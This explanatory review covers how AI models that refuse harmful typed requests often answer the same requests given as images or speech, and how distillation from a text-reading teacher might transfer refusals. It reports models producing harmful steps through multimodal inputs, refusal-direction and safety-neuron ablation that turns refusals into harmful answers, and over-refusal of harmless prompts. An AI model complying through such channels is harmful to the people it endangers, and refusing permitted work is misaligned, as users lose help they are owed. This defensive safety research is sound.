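# Transferring safety behaviour from text to images and audio by distillation from a text-reading teacher

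## Models that read, see and hear, and how one model is trained on another's answers

Many language models now accept images and audio as well as text. Their developers train them to decline harmful requests, but a model that declines a request in one of these forms may answer the same request in another. One proposed remedy is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher reads a text version of an image or recording, the student receives the image or recording itself, and training moves the student's answers closer to the teacher's.

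*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem. MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that accepts text, images and audio, refused a typed request for detailed steps for producing content that degrades people of one gender. When the request appeared as words in an image, with a short typed instruction beside it, the model began giving the steps but then switched to warnings, so its answer was harmless but not a refusal. When a synthetic voice spoke the request alongside the image, the model gave the harmful steps in detail.

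Speech also had a large effect without the image. Across the benchmark, the model gave harmful answers to 15.6% of typed requests, 49.8% of spoken requests and 62.3% of requests drawn as words in an image. Newer models vary widely in how often they decline harmful requests shown as rendered text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that Qwen3.5-9B declined every such request they tested, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking declined 61.7%.

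### Counting refusals and harmful answers

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. *VoiceBench* (2024), a test of voice assistants, counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a set phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method takes little compute but misses refusals that are worded differently. Li and colleagues instead have a second language model label each answer.

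The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. An "attack" can be a plain request, with no attempt to trick the model. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), for instance, the rate is the fraction of answers to 100 harmful prompts that a classifier marks as harmful.

The two rates need not add up to 100%. MiniCPM-o-2.6 declined 66.5% of the typed requests and answered 15.6% harmfully. In the remaining 18% or so it did neither, as with the list of steps that turned into warnings. Both rates can also mislead, because a model that cannot make out the words in a picture will give a useless answer, which is usually harmless. Pan and colleagues therefore ask the model separately to describe each input, and compute both rates only over the inputs it described correctly.

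A model that declined everything would score perfectly on both measures, so a third is needed for over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests. Over-refusal can depend on the input channel as much as refusal does. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attaching a blank image to harmless prompts that sound alarming raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12% to 63%, while its refusal rate on plainly neutral prompts stayed at 2%. If over-refusal isn't measured, any training method that makes a model decline more images can look successful.

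### How pixels and sound reach a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, passes the sequence of vectors through many layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Images and audio must be converted into vectors of the same length as the token vectors before the model can process them in the same sequence as text.

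The usual design does this in two steps, and Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, offer an unusually clean example. An image encoder with about 400 million parameters cuts the picture into patches and produces one vector per patch. An adapter with 50 million parameters (other names are projector and connector) then converts each patch vector into one that fits the language model, here the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. In symbols, for an image x and a typed question q:

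Z = adapter(encoder(x))

p(answer | x, q) = language model(answer | [Z ; vectors of q])

The square brackets mean that the picture's vectors and the question's vectors form one sequence. Lee and colleagues trained only the adapter and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. GLM-5.2, which has no vision of its own, scored 42.3% without the images and 56.8% with them on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures. So a language model can use images without changes to its weights, but this does not show that its refusal behaviour carries over to images.

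Models process audio in much the same way. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) describes an encoder that receives a spectrogram, a chart of how the energy at each pitch changes over time, and cuts it into patches as if it were a picture. The adapter sometimes has to do more than it does for images. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), it has twelve layers because the encoder's output is still close to raw sound and the adapter must make it more like text.

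A few recent models drop the encoder. Gemma-4 12B, for example, feeds 48-by-48-pixel squares of an image and 40-millisecond slices of sound into the language model after a single linear step. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* that the model's first twelve layers take over the encoder's job, so models with and without an encoder differ less than they seem to.

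The model doesn't produce a transcript in either design. A typed word enters as one or a few vectors of the kind used throughout its text training, while a photograph of that word enters as a series of patch vectors. Lee and colleagues measured how far apart the two are in GLM-5.2, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector starts at 0.02, rises to 0.46 twelve layers in, and reaches 0.91 at layer 77, near the end. The two channels converge late, and similar averages do not establish that a particular harmful phrase triggers the same refusal as an image as it does as text.

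An alternative is to transcribe the audio first and let a text model answer. *VoiceBench* includes systems that do this, with a speech recogniser in front of an ordinary language model. They keep the text model's refusals. *X-OPD* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this approach makes replies slower and loses intonation, emotion and surrounding sound. Distillation from a text-reading teacher needs the transcript only during training.

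### Distillation, one token at a time

Suppose the model has received a harmful request and is about to write the first token of its answer. To keep the arithmetic short, assume there are only three possible tokens. The probabilities below are made up.

| | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | Hard-target loss | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | | |
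| Student A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Student B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

With a hard target, the student learns from a single token the teacher wrote, here "Sorry". The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the student's probability for that token, so it doesn't reflect that "Unfortunately" would have been almost as good. The student learns from all of the teacher's probabilities when the target is soft, including the near-zero probability for "Sure".

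Soft targets need a measure of how far one row lies from another, and the standard one is KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For two distributions P and Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

summed over all tokens a. It is zero when the two are equal and it is not symmetric. Forward KL puts the teacher first, so the teacher's probabilities weight each discrepancy. Student A then pays heavily for neglecting "Unfortunately", while student B's habit of opening with "Sure" one time in five costs it almost nothing, since the teacher gives that token a weight of only 0.01. Reverse KL puts the student first. Now B pays for every bit of probability it spends on a token the teacher considers unlikely, and A comes out slightly ahead.

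That is a real difference for safety, because A complies with the request one time in a hundred and B one time in five. As Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the difference matters only when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. A student that works from a blurred photograph may well be unable to do so when its teacher reads clean text.

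In off-policy distillation, the teacher or some other source writes the answers, and the student learns to predict each next token. The student therefore practises only on sentences that someone else began. If it starts its own answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here are", it has had no training in how to switch to a refusal from there. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation theory, in which a small error rate ε on the teacher's own path can grow into a total error of order εT² over an answer of T steps.

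On-policy distillation has the student write the answer and the teacher score each token of it. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the first arrangement to watching a grandmaster play and the second to having each of one's own moves graded. In the speech version by Cao and colleagues, the teacher has the transcript T, the student has the recording S, and the score of the student's token y at position t is

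ln p_teacher(y_t | T, y_<t) − ln p_student(y_t | S, y_<t),

where y_<t stands for everything the student has written so far. If student B writes "Sure", the score is ln(0.01/0.20), about −3.0, and training makes that token less likely. If it writes "Sorry", the score is about +0.2. Averaged over the tokens B would write, the score comes to −0.43, which is its reverse KL with a minus sign.

One weakness of the method is that a negative score makes a token less likely without indicating which token should replace it. Another is that the teacher must judge sentences it would never have begun. Song and Zheng report that in mathematical reasoning, a fixed teacher continues a student's partial answer less accurately the longer that partial answer is. A teacher that refuses from the first word may be poor at teaching a student to stop in the third sentence of a harmful answer.

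Self-distillation uses the same model as teacher and student but gives the two copies different inputs. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) does this with text. A frozen copy of the model, with an extra passage about safety in its context, scores the answers of a copy that lacks the passage. The passage is privileged information, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal available in training but not at test time. For speech, the teacher would read the transcript and the student would hear the recording. A transcript is an unusual kind of privileged information because, if the recording is clear, it contains nothing that the student could not in principle hear. The teacher can also be a separate model. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses a language model with safety built into its first round of training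 to make an image-reading model safer, without changing the student's visual parts.

### Three kinds of text rendering

The teacher receives an image or recording only as a text rendering, which is a written version of it. There are three kinds of rendering, and they lose very different amounts of information.

A transcript of clear speech keeps nearly all the words. When Pan and colleagues ran a speech recogniser over their synthetic recordings, 98.4% of the transcripts matched the intended words exactly at the first attempt, and 95.2% did with background noise added. But a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and apparent age, and what is happening in the room. Losing this information can affect refusals. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests audio models on harmless requests that sound harmful, adding a written description of the background context lowered over-refusal.

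Words read off an image are similar as long as the image is mostly words. Pan and colleagues got 97.8% exact matches, but a program had drawn their images, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a phone photograph of a crumpled note would give. The layout and any picture around the words are lost.

A caption of a natural scene is different, because the person or model writing it has to choose what to mention. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CaptionQA*, had models caption 657 images and then gave a text-only model 33,027 questions to answer from the captions alone. Scores from the captions were 9.2% to 16.4% lower than scores from the images for strong proprietary models, and 11% to 32.4% lower for open models. *Read Before You Use* (2026) took 245 cases in which a stored image contained enough information to answer a question, and replaced the image with a caption. Only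 60.8% of the captions by GPT-4o mini, and 67.3% of those by a small open model, still contained enough to answer it. One omitted detail was that someone had crossed out the dates on a whiteboard.

A safety decision may need less detail from the caption than those everyday questions did (a caption is unlikely to omit a gun) or more (the label on a bottle may matter). *SafeCap* (2026) addresses this directly. A text-only model answers from the caption, another model answers from the image, and a judge checks whether both recognised a risk or neither did. The check measures agreement, so a danger that both models miss can still pass.

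Captions nonetheless work as teaching material in some systems. In *H-OPD* (2026), a vision model writes a description of the picture suited to the task, and a text-only teacher reads it instead of the picture.

### The proposal as an argument

Five premises lead to the proposal's conclusion that a model trained in this way will handle harmful images and speech about as safely as its teacher handles text.

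1. **The teacher decides safely when it reads the text.** If MiniCPM-o-2.6 were its own teacher, perfect copying would bring its attack success rate on images of words down from 62.3% to about 15.6%, and no further.

2. **The student can recover from the raw input what the text says.** Whatever the text states and the student cannot work out is teacher-only information. Suppose a person types out a note that is illegible in the photograph. The teacher declines because of the words, and the student can only learn to decline illegible notes.

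3. **The text keeps everything the safe decision depends on.** Whatever the raw input contains and the text leaves out is student-only information. If a caption reads "a man holding a bottle" and the label says bleach, the teacher may give a friendly answer to "can I drink this?", and training will push the student, which could have read the label, towards the same answer.

4. **Matching the teacher on training pairs carries over to real images and speech.** The pairs are often artificial. Cao and colleagues had a model rewrite typed prompts in a spoken style, turned them into audio with a speech synthesiser and threw out recordings in which a recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. Mumbling, strong accents and bad microphones are scarce in such a set.

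5. **The safe decision is copied without the teacher's faults.** A teacher that declines to explain how to kill a frozen computer program offers that refusal as a target too, and nothing in a KL divergence separates it from a refusal worth having.

The method works if all the premises hold, but it can still help if one partly fails. A teacher with mediocre captions could still make a student safer, provided the errors in the teacher's answers do less harm than the student's existing safety gap. The amount of harm depends on which premise fails, since an illegible note leads to needless refusals, while a label the caption doesn't mention leads to dangerous help.

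## Why a request refused in text may be answered when shown or spoken

The gap in refusal rates between input channels is very large in some models and absent in others. In *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six open speech models on the AdvBench part of *VoiceBench*, a set of bluntly worded harmful requests. They also gave the typed requests to each model's backbone, the text model that its developers had extended to speech. The first three columns below give the percentage of harmful requests refused, and the last gives the percentage of spoken multiple-choice science questions answered correctly, where guessing would score about 25%.

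| Model | Backbone, typed | Typed | Spoken | Spoken science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Omni | 96.54 | 98.46 | 11.35 | 27.47 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 95.39 | 92.88 | 57.50 | 26.59 |
| Freeze-Omni | 98.27 | – | 97.30 | 30.98 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 99.80 | 96.73 | 96.73 | 49.45 |
| MiniCPM | 98.85 | 98.84 | 97.69 | 78.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.85 | 99.80 | 99.80 | 81.09 |

LLaMA-Omni declines nearly every harmful request when it is typed but about one in nine when it is spoken, while Qwen2.5-Omni declines typed and spoken requests equally often. *MUSE* (2026) tested recent models on 200 harmful requests, half of them from AdvBench, and found that they also declined most of them in every form tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 93% as text and 96% as images. Gemini 3 Flash declined 92% as text, 96% as images and 95% as audio, and Qwen3-Omni declined 95% to 97% in each of the three forms.

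However, requests that nearly every model declines can show only a small gap. Qwen2-Audio has no gap in the table, but Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, found its safety about 31% worse for speech than for text on 1,400 requests from 14 categories. Phi-4-Multimodal's safety was about 22% worse for speech. Both figures cover only requests that the model had understood.

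Models are also more likely to answer a harmful request when it arrives through more than one channel. In tests by Pan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 3.9% of requests that came as text, image, video or speech alone. The rate rose to 20.5% when the harmful phrase was in an image, video or recording and a typed instruction referred to it, and to 28.8% when sound and vision both carried the phrase. *MMAligner* (2026) likewise reports that refusal rates fell by 26% for GPT-5.4-mini and 22% for Gemini 3 Flash when harmful requests moved from text alone to a mix of text and images. Rendering these requests as text would put their parts back into one message, so a text-reading teacher may help most with them.

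The gap has three possible causes. The model may not understand the input. It may understand the input, but the input may not trigger whatever makes it decline typed requests. Or training on images or audio may have weakened its refusals in general, including those of typed requests.

### Requests the model does not understand

Poor comprehension alone probably doesn't explain why LLaMA-Omni declines only 11% of harmful spoken requests. It may not follow what it hears, since it scores close to guessing on spoken science questions, against 79% on typed ones. But Freeze-Omni does almost as badly on the spoken questions and still declines 97% of harmful spoken requests, so a model evidently needs less understanding to spot a blunt harmful request than to answer an exam question.

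Misunderstood requests also distort safety measurements. Suppose a model is given 100 harmful spoken requests, understands 60 of them and answers 30 of those harmfully. Its attack success rate is 30% over all requests but 50% over the ones it understood. A second model with the same safety training but worse speech recognition would look safer by the first measure. Pan and colleagues therefore count only the inputs that a model described correctly.

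A model's refusal rate can fall without the model helping more, because a confused answer is not a refusal. In *MUSE*, GPT-4o refused 96% of requests as text and only 71% as images, but none of its valid answers to the images fully complied. *MUSE* doesn't count non-responsive answers as refusals, so the 25-point drop doesn't mean that GPT-4o helped with a quarter of the requests.

A model can also describe an input correctly and miss why it is dangerous. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) asked nine models what the user making a spoken request intended to do and what harm would follow, and compared the answers with whether each model had declined. For seven of the nine, all of them open models, the most common failure was that the model neither recognised the harm nor declined. A text-reading teacher that recognises the harm could help a student that understands the words and lacks only the judgement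 to see the danger, but it can do much less for one that cannot make out the words.

How often that happens with images depends on whether they show words or things. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" with pictures in 1,516 multiple-choice exam questions. They kept only questions that a model could still answer from captions of the pictures. All 42 models they tested did worse with the pictures. Accuracy fell by 19.6 percentage points on average, with a drop of 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 47.4 for InternVL2-8B.

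For nine of the models, Hua and colleagues also replaced the pictures with images of the written words. Seven scored only 0.4 to 7.0 points lower than on text. GPT-5.1 answered 98.0% of the questions as text, 97.6% with images of the words and 90.3% with pictures. The other two, InternVL3-1B and LLaVA-OV-7B, are weak models that lost almost as much with images of the words as with pictures. Blank white images barely changed any model's score, so the extra length of the input did not cause the losses.

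These are exam scores, not refusals, but they show which text renderings give the teacher information that the student can't get from its own input. A capable student can usually read the words on a sign or in a screenshot that its teacher receives as text. But if the teacher reads the word "detonator" and the student sees a photograph of one, the student may not recognise the object.

Training can reduce this difficulty. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 116,722 conversations in which pictures replaced some of the user's words but the answers were unchanged. This narrowed the model's gap from 23.2 points to 16.7, whereas training a copy on the same conversations as plain text widened it to 26.8. The procedure resembles off-policy distillation from a text-reading teacher, since the answers were written for the typed versions of the questions.

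### Hidden states that refusal does not respond to

*MMAligner* attributes the drops in refusal it reports to the safety mechanism, not to perception. In one check, GPT-5.4-mini sorted the answers that were not refusals by whether they addressed the harmful intent, partly addressed it or went off topic.

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues paired each of 1,110 malicious typed requests with a harmless picture that the model did not need in order to answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, answered 1.91% of the requests unsafely when they came alone, 61.53% when they came with the pictures, and 56.87% when they came with a blank image. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the increase, because the request was typed every time and the model could read it equally well.

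Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. When they plotted these vectors in two dimensions, inputs with an image lay in a different region from inputs without one, even if the image was blank or mostly noise. Their hypothesis is that the refusal learned from text works in the region where text inputs lie, and that adding any image moves the input out of it. For a request x and an image img they write

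h(x, img) = h\*(x, img) + α · [h(x, blank) − h(x)],

where h is the model's hidden state and h\* is the state it would have if it used the picture's content without being displaced. The number α, between 0 and 1, gives the strength of the displacement. To estimate the part in brackets, they ran each request with and without a meaningless image. Subtracting that difference from the hidden states while the model answered cut the unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, with no further training. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 68.03% to 66.14%.

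The separate regions are weak evidence on their own, because a model has to represent somehow that an image is present. The correction is stronger evidence. It made the model refuse again without teaching it anything, so the model must still have had the ability to refuse.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to find the layers at which refusal starts. They collected 20,531 toxic images and had a model caption each one. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic response for 88.7% of the captions about knives and 5.4% of the matching pictures. For captions that a model declined, they converted the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the next word, and looked for the layer where "sorry" and similar words gained the most over the layer before. In symbols, for a word w at layer j, the gain is

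D_j(w) = ln( P_j(w) / P_{j−1}(w) ).

At the layers Xu and colleagues identified, the similarity between the hidden states of a picture and its caption was much lower than the similarity score a separate image-and-text model gave the pair. When they added the caption's average hidden state to the picture's, the models declined more of the pictures, especially when they added it at those layers. They then designed a training method around this finding. However, adding the caption's hidden state also gives the model the caption's content, so the experiment can't show whether the model had represented the picture's meaning in the wrong way or had never extracted it.

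If the hidden-state account is right, it supports distilling from a text-reading teacher. The student can already refuse, and in the test by Liu and colleagues it also has the information that should trigger a refusal. Training has to connect that information to the refusal, and a teacher that reads the same request as text supplies the correct response to train towards.

Both studies used older models, however, and newer ones react to images less predictably. Li and colleagues tested ten and found that adding a blank image to a harmful typed request often made refusal more likely. It raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 85.6% to 95.6% and Gemma-4-31B's from 94.5% to 98.2%, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 90.7% to 85.2%.

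### Safety neurons for text and for pictures

Li and colleagues measured refusal in ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, in more detail than any of the studies above, and then looked for its source inside the models. They chose 472 harmful requests that at least eight of the models refused as plain text and combined each with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the request's own words in print, in handwriting and as a poster. Each combination came with one of three typed queries: the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image.

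When the harmful request was typed, the image made little difference for most models, and five of the ten declined more than 90% of these requests in every condition. When the question was harmless and unrelated, nine of the ten declined fewer than 26% of cases that included a harmful picture. This is not a safety failure, since answering a harmless question is usually right.

The neutral instruction is the most informative test because all the harm is then in the image. Every model declined rendered words more often than natural harmful pictures:

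| Model | Harmful picture | Rendered words |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 10.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.4% | 100.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models refuse more often when they can read more harmful text in the image. Part of the difference may simply be that a picture rarely conveys a request as exactly as a sentence does, and the *TokenSwap* results suggest that models also recognise pictures less well. Either way, a text-reading teacher has little to add on requests rendered as images of text, which several of these models already refuse about as reliably as typed ones. There is more to gain on natural pictures, but the teacher has to rely on a caption for those.

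Li and colleagues searched the models for safety neurons, single internal values that cause refusal. They replaced each candidate value with its average over harmless inputs, as if the request had looked safe, and measured how much the probability of opening with a refusal fell. After each round, they held the neurons already found at these averages and searched again, because other neurons can cause the refusal instead. In three rounds with typed requests, they found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model, with an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of all neurons. The same search with 2,417 harmful pictures found between zero and nine.

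Switching off the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average, while switching off the visual neurons changed it by about one point. When only the picture was harmful, switching off the text neurons still lowered refusal by 20 points. Switching off the visual neurons raised it by 5 points on average, with results ranging from a 6.9-point fall to a 24-point rise. These models therefore refuse harmful pictures partly through the same neurons they use to refuse harmful text. This supports using a text-reading teacher, because training may not have to build a separate refusal mechanism for images.

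Switching off the few visual neurons lowered refusal by a median of 17 points on pictures from the collections used to find them. On other pictures, refusal changed by less than 4 points in seven of the eight models that had such neurons. A refusal learned from one collection of pictures may therefore depend on how those pictures look, in which case the training might not carry over to real inputs.

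Li and colleagues also removed directions from the hidden states, each a combination of many internal values along which harmful and harmless inputs differ. Removing more than about five directions had little further effect on refusal for text, but for pictures the effect kept growing up to 50. They conclude that visual safety needs at least 50 directions.

That number is less certain than the neuron counts. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing one visual direction lowered refusal by 30 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53. But removing random directions also lowered refusal, by 5 points for one and 25 for 50. Subtracting those leaves 25 points for one chosen direction and 28 for 50, so the effect barely grows. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the effect rose from 7 points with five directions to 42 with 50, but without a comparison against random directions, it is unclear how much of that is specific to safety.

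They think closing the gap will probably require training signals applied directly to visual representations. A student that trains on real images gets such signals even if a text-reading teacher sets the targets. If harm in pictures involves many directions, the student will also need a wide range of pictures. In the study, 82.5% of the harmful search pictures came from one dataset. The study also altered only the language model, so it gives little evidence about what the image encoder and the adapter contribute.

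### Refusal of spoken requests

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, studied five audio models with 588 harmful requests and 588 harmless ones on the same subjects, all read by a synthetic voice. At a given layer they took the average hidden state for each group and scaled the difference to length 1, which gives a direction r. They then removed that direction from every hidden state h:

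h′ = h − (h · r) r

They also rescaled the result to its original length. They measured the effect with the refusal margin, which compares how likely the model is to begin with words such as "Sorry" and how likely it is to begin with words such as "Sure". A positive margin means the model leans towards refusing.

Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni's language model lowered the margin by 7.10, from 6.85 to just below zero. Removing the corresponding direction where audio enters the language model changed the margin by only 0.013. The other four models showed the same contrast. Foo and Lee also computed a direction from typed requests alone. Removing it while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech.

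A model that refuses a spoken request therefore seems to rely largely on the refusal it learned from text. That suits a teacher that reads transcripts, at least when the speech is clear. Images may work similarly. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that refusal directions derived from text transfer to images and video, though they cause over-refusal without a correction.

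Several details weaken the result for speech. The harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so the direction may partly reflect phrasing. With naturally worded harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. A lower margin also doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction lowered the margin by a similar amount in Qwen2.5-Omni and DeSTA2.5, but it turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's. Foo and Lee also left out LLaMA-Omni, which refused almost nothing, so their study can't explain the largest gap in the first table.

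### Whether training on a new channel wears refusals down

In the models compared, there is little sign that learning to see or hear damaged refusals in general, because they decline typed requests about as often as their backbones do. Among the speech models that Wang and colleagues tested, Qwen2-Audio shows the largest drop, 3.1 percentage points, and LLaMA-Omni declines slightly more typed requests than its backbone. Other abilities suffered much more, with LLaMA-Omni scoring 51% on following typed instructions, against 77% for its backbone. The three image models of Xu and colleagues also stayed within three points of their backbones on toxic text in every category.

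Freeze-Omni adds speech to a text model without changing the text model's weights. It declines 97.3% of harmful spoken requests, so a text model can refuse harmful spoken requests without any change to its own weights. This is only one model, however, and Qwen2.5-Omni does at least as well.

Typed tests cannot detect every kind of damage to a model's safety behaviour. If the spoken training examples all end in helpful answers, a model may learn to answer any spoken request while still refusing harmful typed ones. That would fit LLaMA-Omni's figures, but none of these studies tested for it.

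The choice of teacher depends on which cause applies. A model that still refuses typed requests can act as its own teacher, but one that has lost those refusals would pass on the loss, so its original backbone would be the better teacher. Judging by AdvBench, all five speech models with scores for typed requests could teach themselves, though AdvBench's requests are blunt and harder ones might reveal losses.

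## What a text model can teach about refusing

The proposal's first premise is that the teacher responds safely when it reads the text, and most of the models compared so far do so on blunt requests. The student receives only the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next token, not its reasons for declining, so a safe teacher helps only as far as those probabilities convey its safe behaviour.

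### Recognising harm, deciding and wording

To decline a harmful request, a model normally recognises the harm, decides to decline and writes an answer, but it can do one of these without the others. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models have one direction in their hidden states for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. Their summary adds that a model may refuse an instruction it judges harmless.

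A token-by-token target most directly conveys the teacher's decision whether to refuse. If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.50 and "Sure" 0.01, the student learns to decline this input, and it learns the wording from the later tokens. The target doesn't show what was harmful unless the teacher writes out its reasoning. Otherwise the student has to infer that from which inputs the teacher declines and which it answers, so the training set needs both kinds.

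In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) trained Llama-3-8B for one round to match a refusing teacher on harmful requests. Without harmless requests in the training mix, the model learned to refuse but not when to refuse, and it gave full help on none of 250 harmless requests that sound alarming. With harmless requests included, it helped with 75.6% of the same 250, compared with 80% before training.

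### A teacher with a safety instruction

The method in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, which Fu, Yu and colleagues call OPSA, relies on an extra instruction c that only the teacher's copy of the model receives. For each request q, the student writes an answer y, and training lowers

Σ_t KL( p_teacher(· | c, q, y_<t) ‖ p_student(· | q, y_<t) ),

the sum over all positions t of the divergence between the two copies' next-token probabilities. In the main experiments, Fu and colleagues average this forward KL with the reverse. Forward KL alone made Qwen3-0.6B less harmful (11.8% of answers instead of 15.4%) but raised its over-refusal from 6.4% to 10.3%.

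For harmful requests, the teacher's instruction begins "This prompt contains a harmful request. Your only allowed action is to refuse." For harmless ones, the instruction is to help. The teacher does not have to recognise harm because the training set already labels each request. The teacher's responses show the student whether to refuse and how to word the answer, and the student learns when to refuse from 40,000 labelled requests. Without such an instruction, a teacher that reads a transcript or caption has to recognise the harm itself.

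Fu and colleagues compared the two copies' probabilities on 500 answers that Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful requests, to see where the instruction makes a difference. The divergence peaks within the first 10 tokens and fades after about 30, and it is large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". This result comes from a single very small model, but other work is consistent with it. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that refusals usually begin within the first 20 tokens. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that, in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the hidden state at the first reasoning token already strongly predicts whether the model will refuse.

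Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, an off-policy method in which the same model writes refusals under a similar instruction and then trains on those that a safety classifier accepts. The table gives percentages, averaged over three sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful, off-policy | Harmful, OPSA | Over-refusal, off-policy | Over-refusal, OPSA |
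|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

OPSA did better on average on both measures, and models trained with it also scored 3 points higher on reasoning and coding tests. The advantage did not hold for every model, since Qwen3-1.7B became much more prone to over-refusal and Qwen3-8B gave slightly more harmful answers. Both methods increased over-refusal, which was below 2% in every model before training.

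The same comparison included training on answers from a separate, much larger model. After this training, the rate of harmful answers was still 34% to 51%, and Qwen3-8B ended up worse than it started. The larger model's answers differ from the self-written ones in more than their source, so this is only weak evidence against separate teachers.

### How much the teacher adds

A teacher helps only if its extra context changes its answers. Fu and colleagues measure this before training with the teacher flip rate, the share of all harmful requests for which the context turns the frozen model's answer from unsafe to safe:

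TFR(c) = (1/N) · Σ_i 1[ answer to q_i is unsafe, and answer to (c, q_i) is safe ].

N is the number of harmful requests, and 1[…] equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. They generated 30 instructions, picked three with low, medium and high flip rates, and trained three models with each. The last two columns below show the percentage of harmful answers on one test set and the percentage of refusals on a set of harmless requests.

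| Model | Flip rate | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0 | 73.0 | 0.3 |
| | 71.3 | 11.4 | 24.8 |
| | 77.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.0 | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| | 58.0 | 15.9 | 8.8 |
| | 66.3 | 9.3 | 19.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9.0 | 75.8 | 4.1 |
| | 35.0 | 40.1 | 16.6 |
| | 54.3 | 34.7 | 16.5 |

Within each model, a higher flip rate always went with less harm after training, a rank correlation of −1.00. But each correlation rests on only three points, so chance alone would produce a perfect negative correlation one time in six. The pattern repeats in all three models, but with the same three instructions in the same order, so these are not three independent tests. Fu and colleagues state that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate, but the last column shows that it rose clearly from the weakest instruction to the other two.

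The flip rate can be adapted to text renderings by replacing the instruction with the rendering. For speech, it is then the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely when it hears them but safely when it reads the transcript. If every answer that isn't a refusal counts as unsafe, LLaMA-Omni's gap between typed and spoken AdvBench requests implies a flip rate of about 87%, higher than any in the table. The true figure may be much lower, because some of LLaMA-Omni's answers to speech are probably confused and harmless. Qwen2.5-Omni declines 99.80% of requests in both forms, so its flip rate is at most 0.2%, and a teacher reading transcripts could add almost nothing on requests this blunt.

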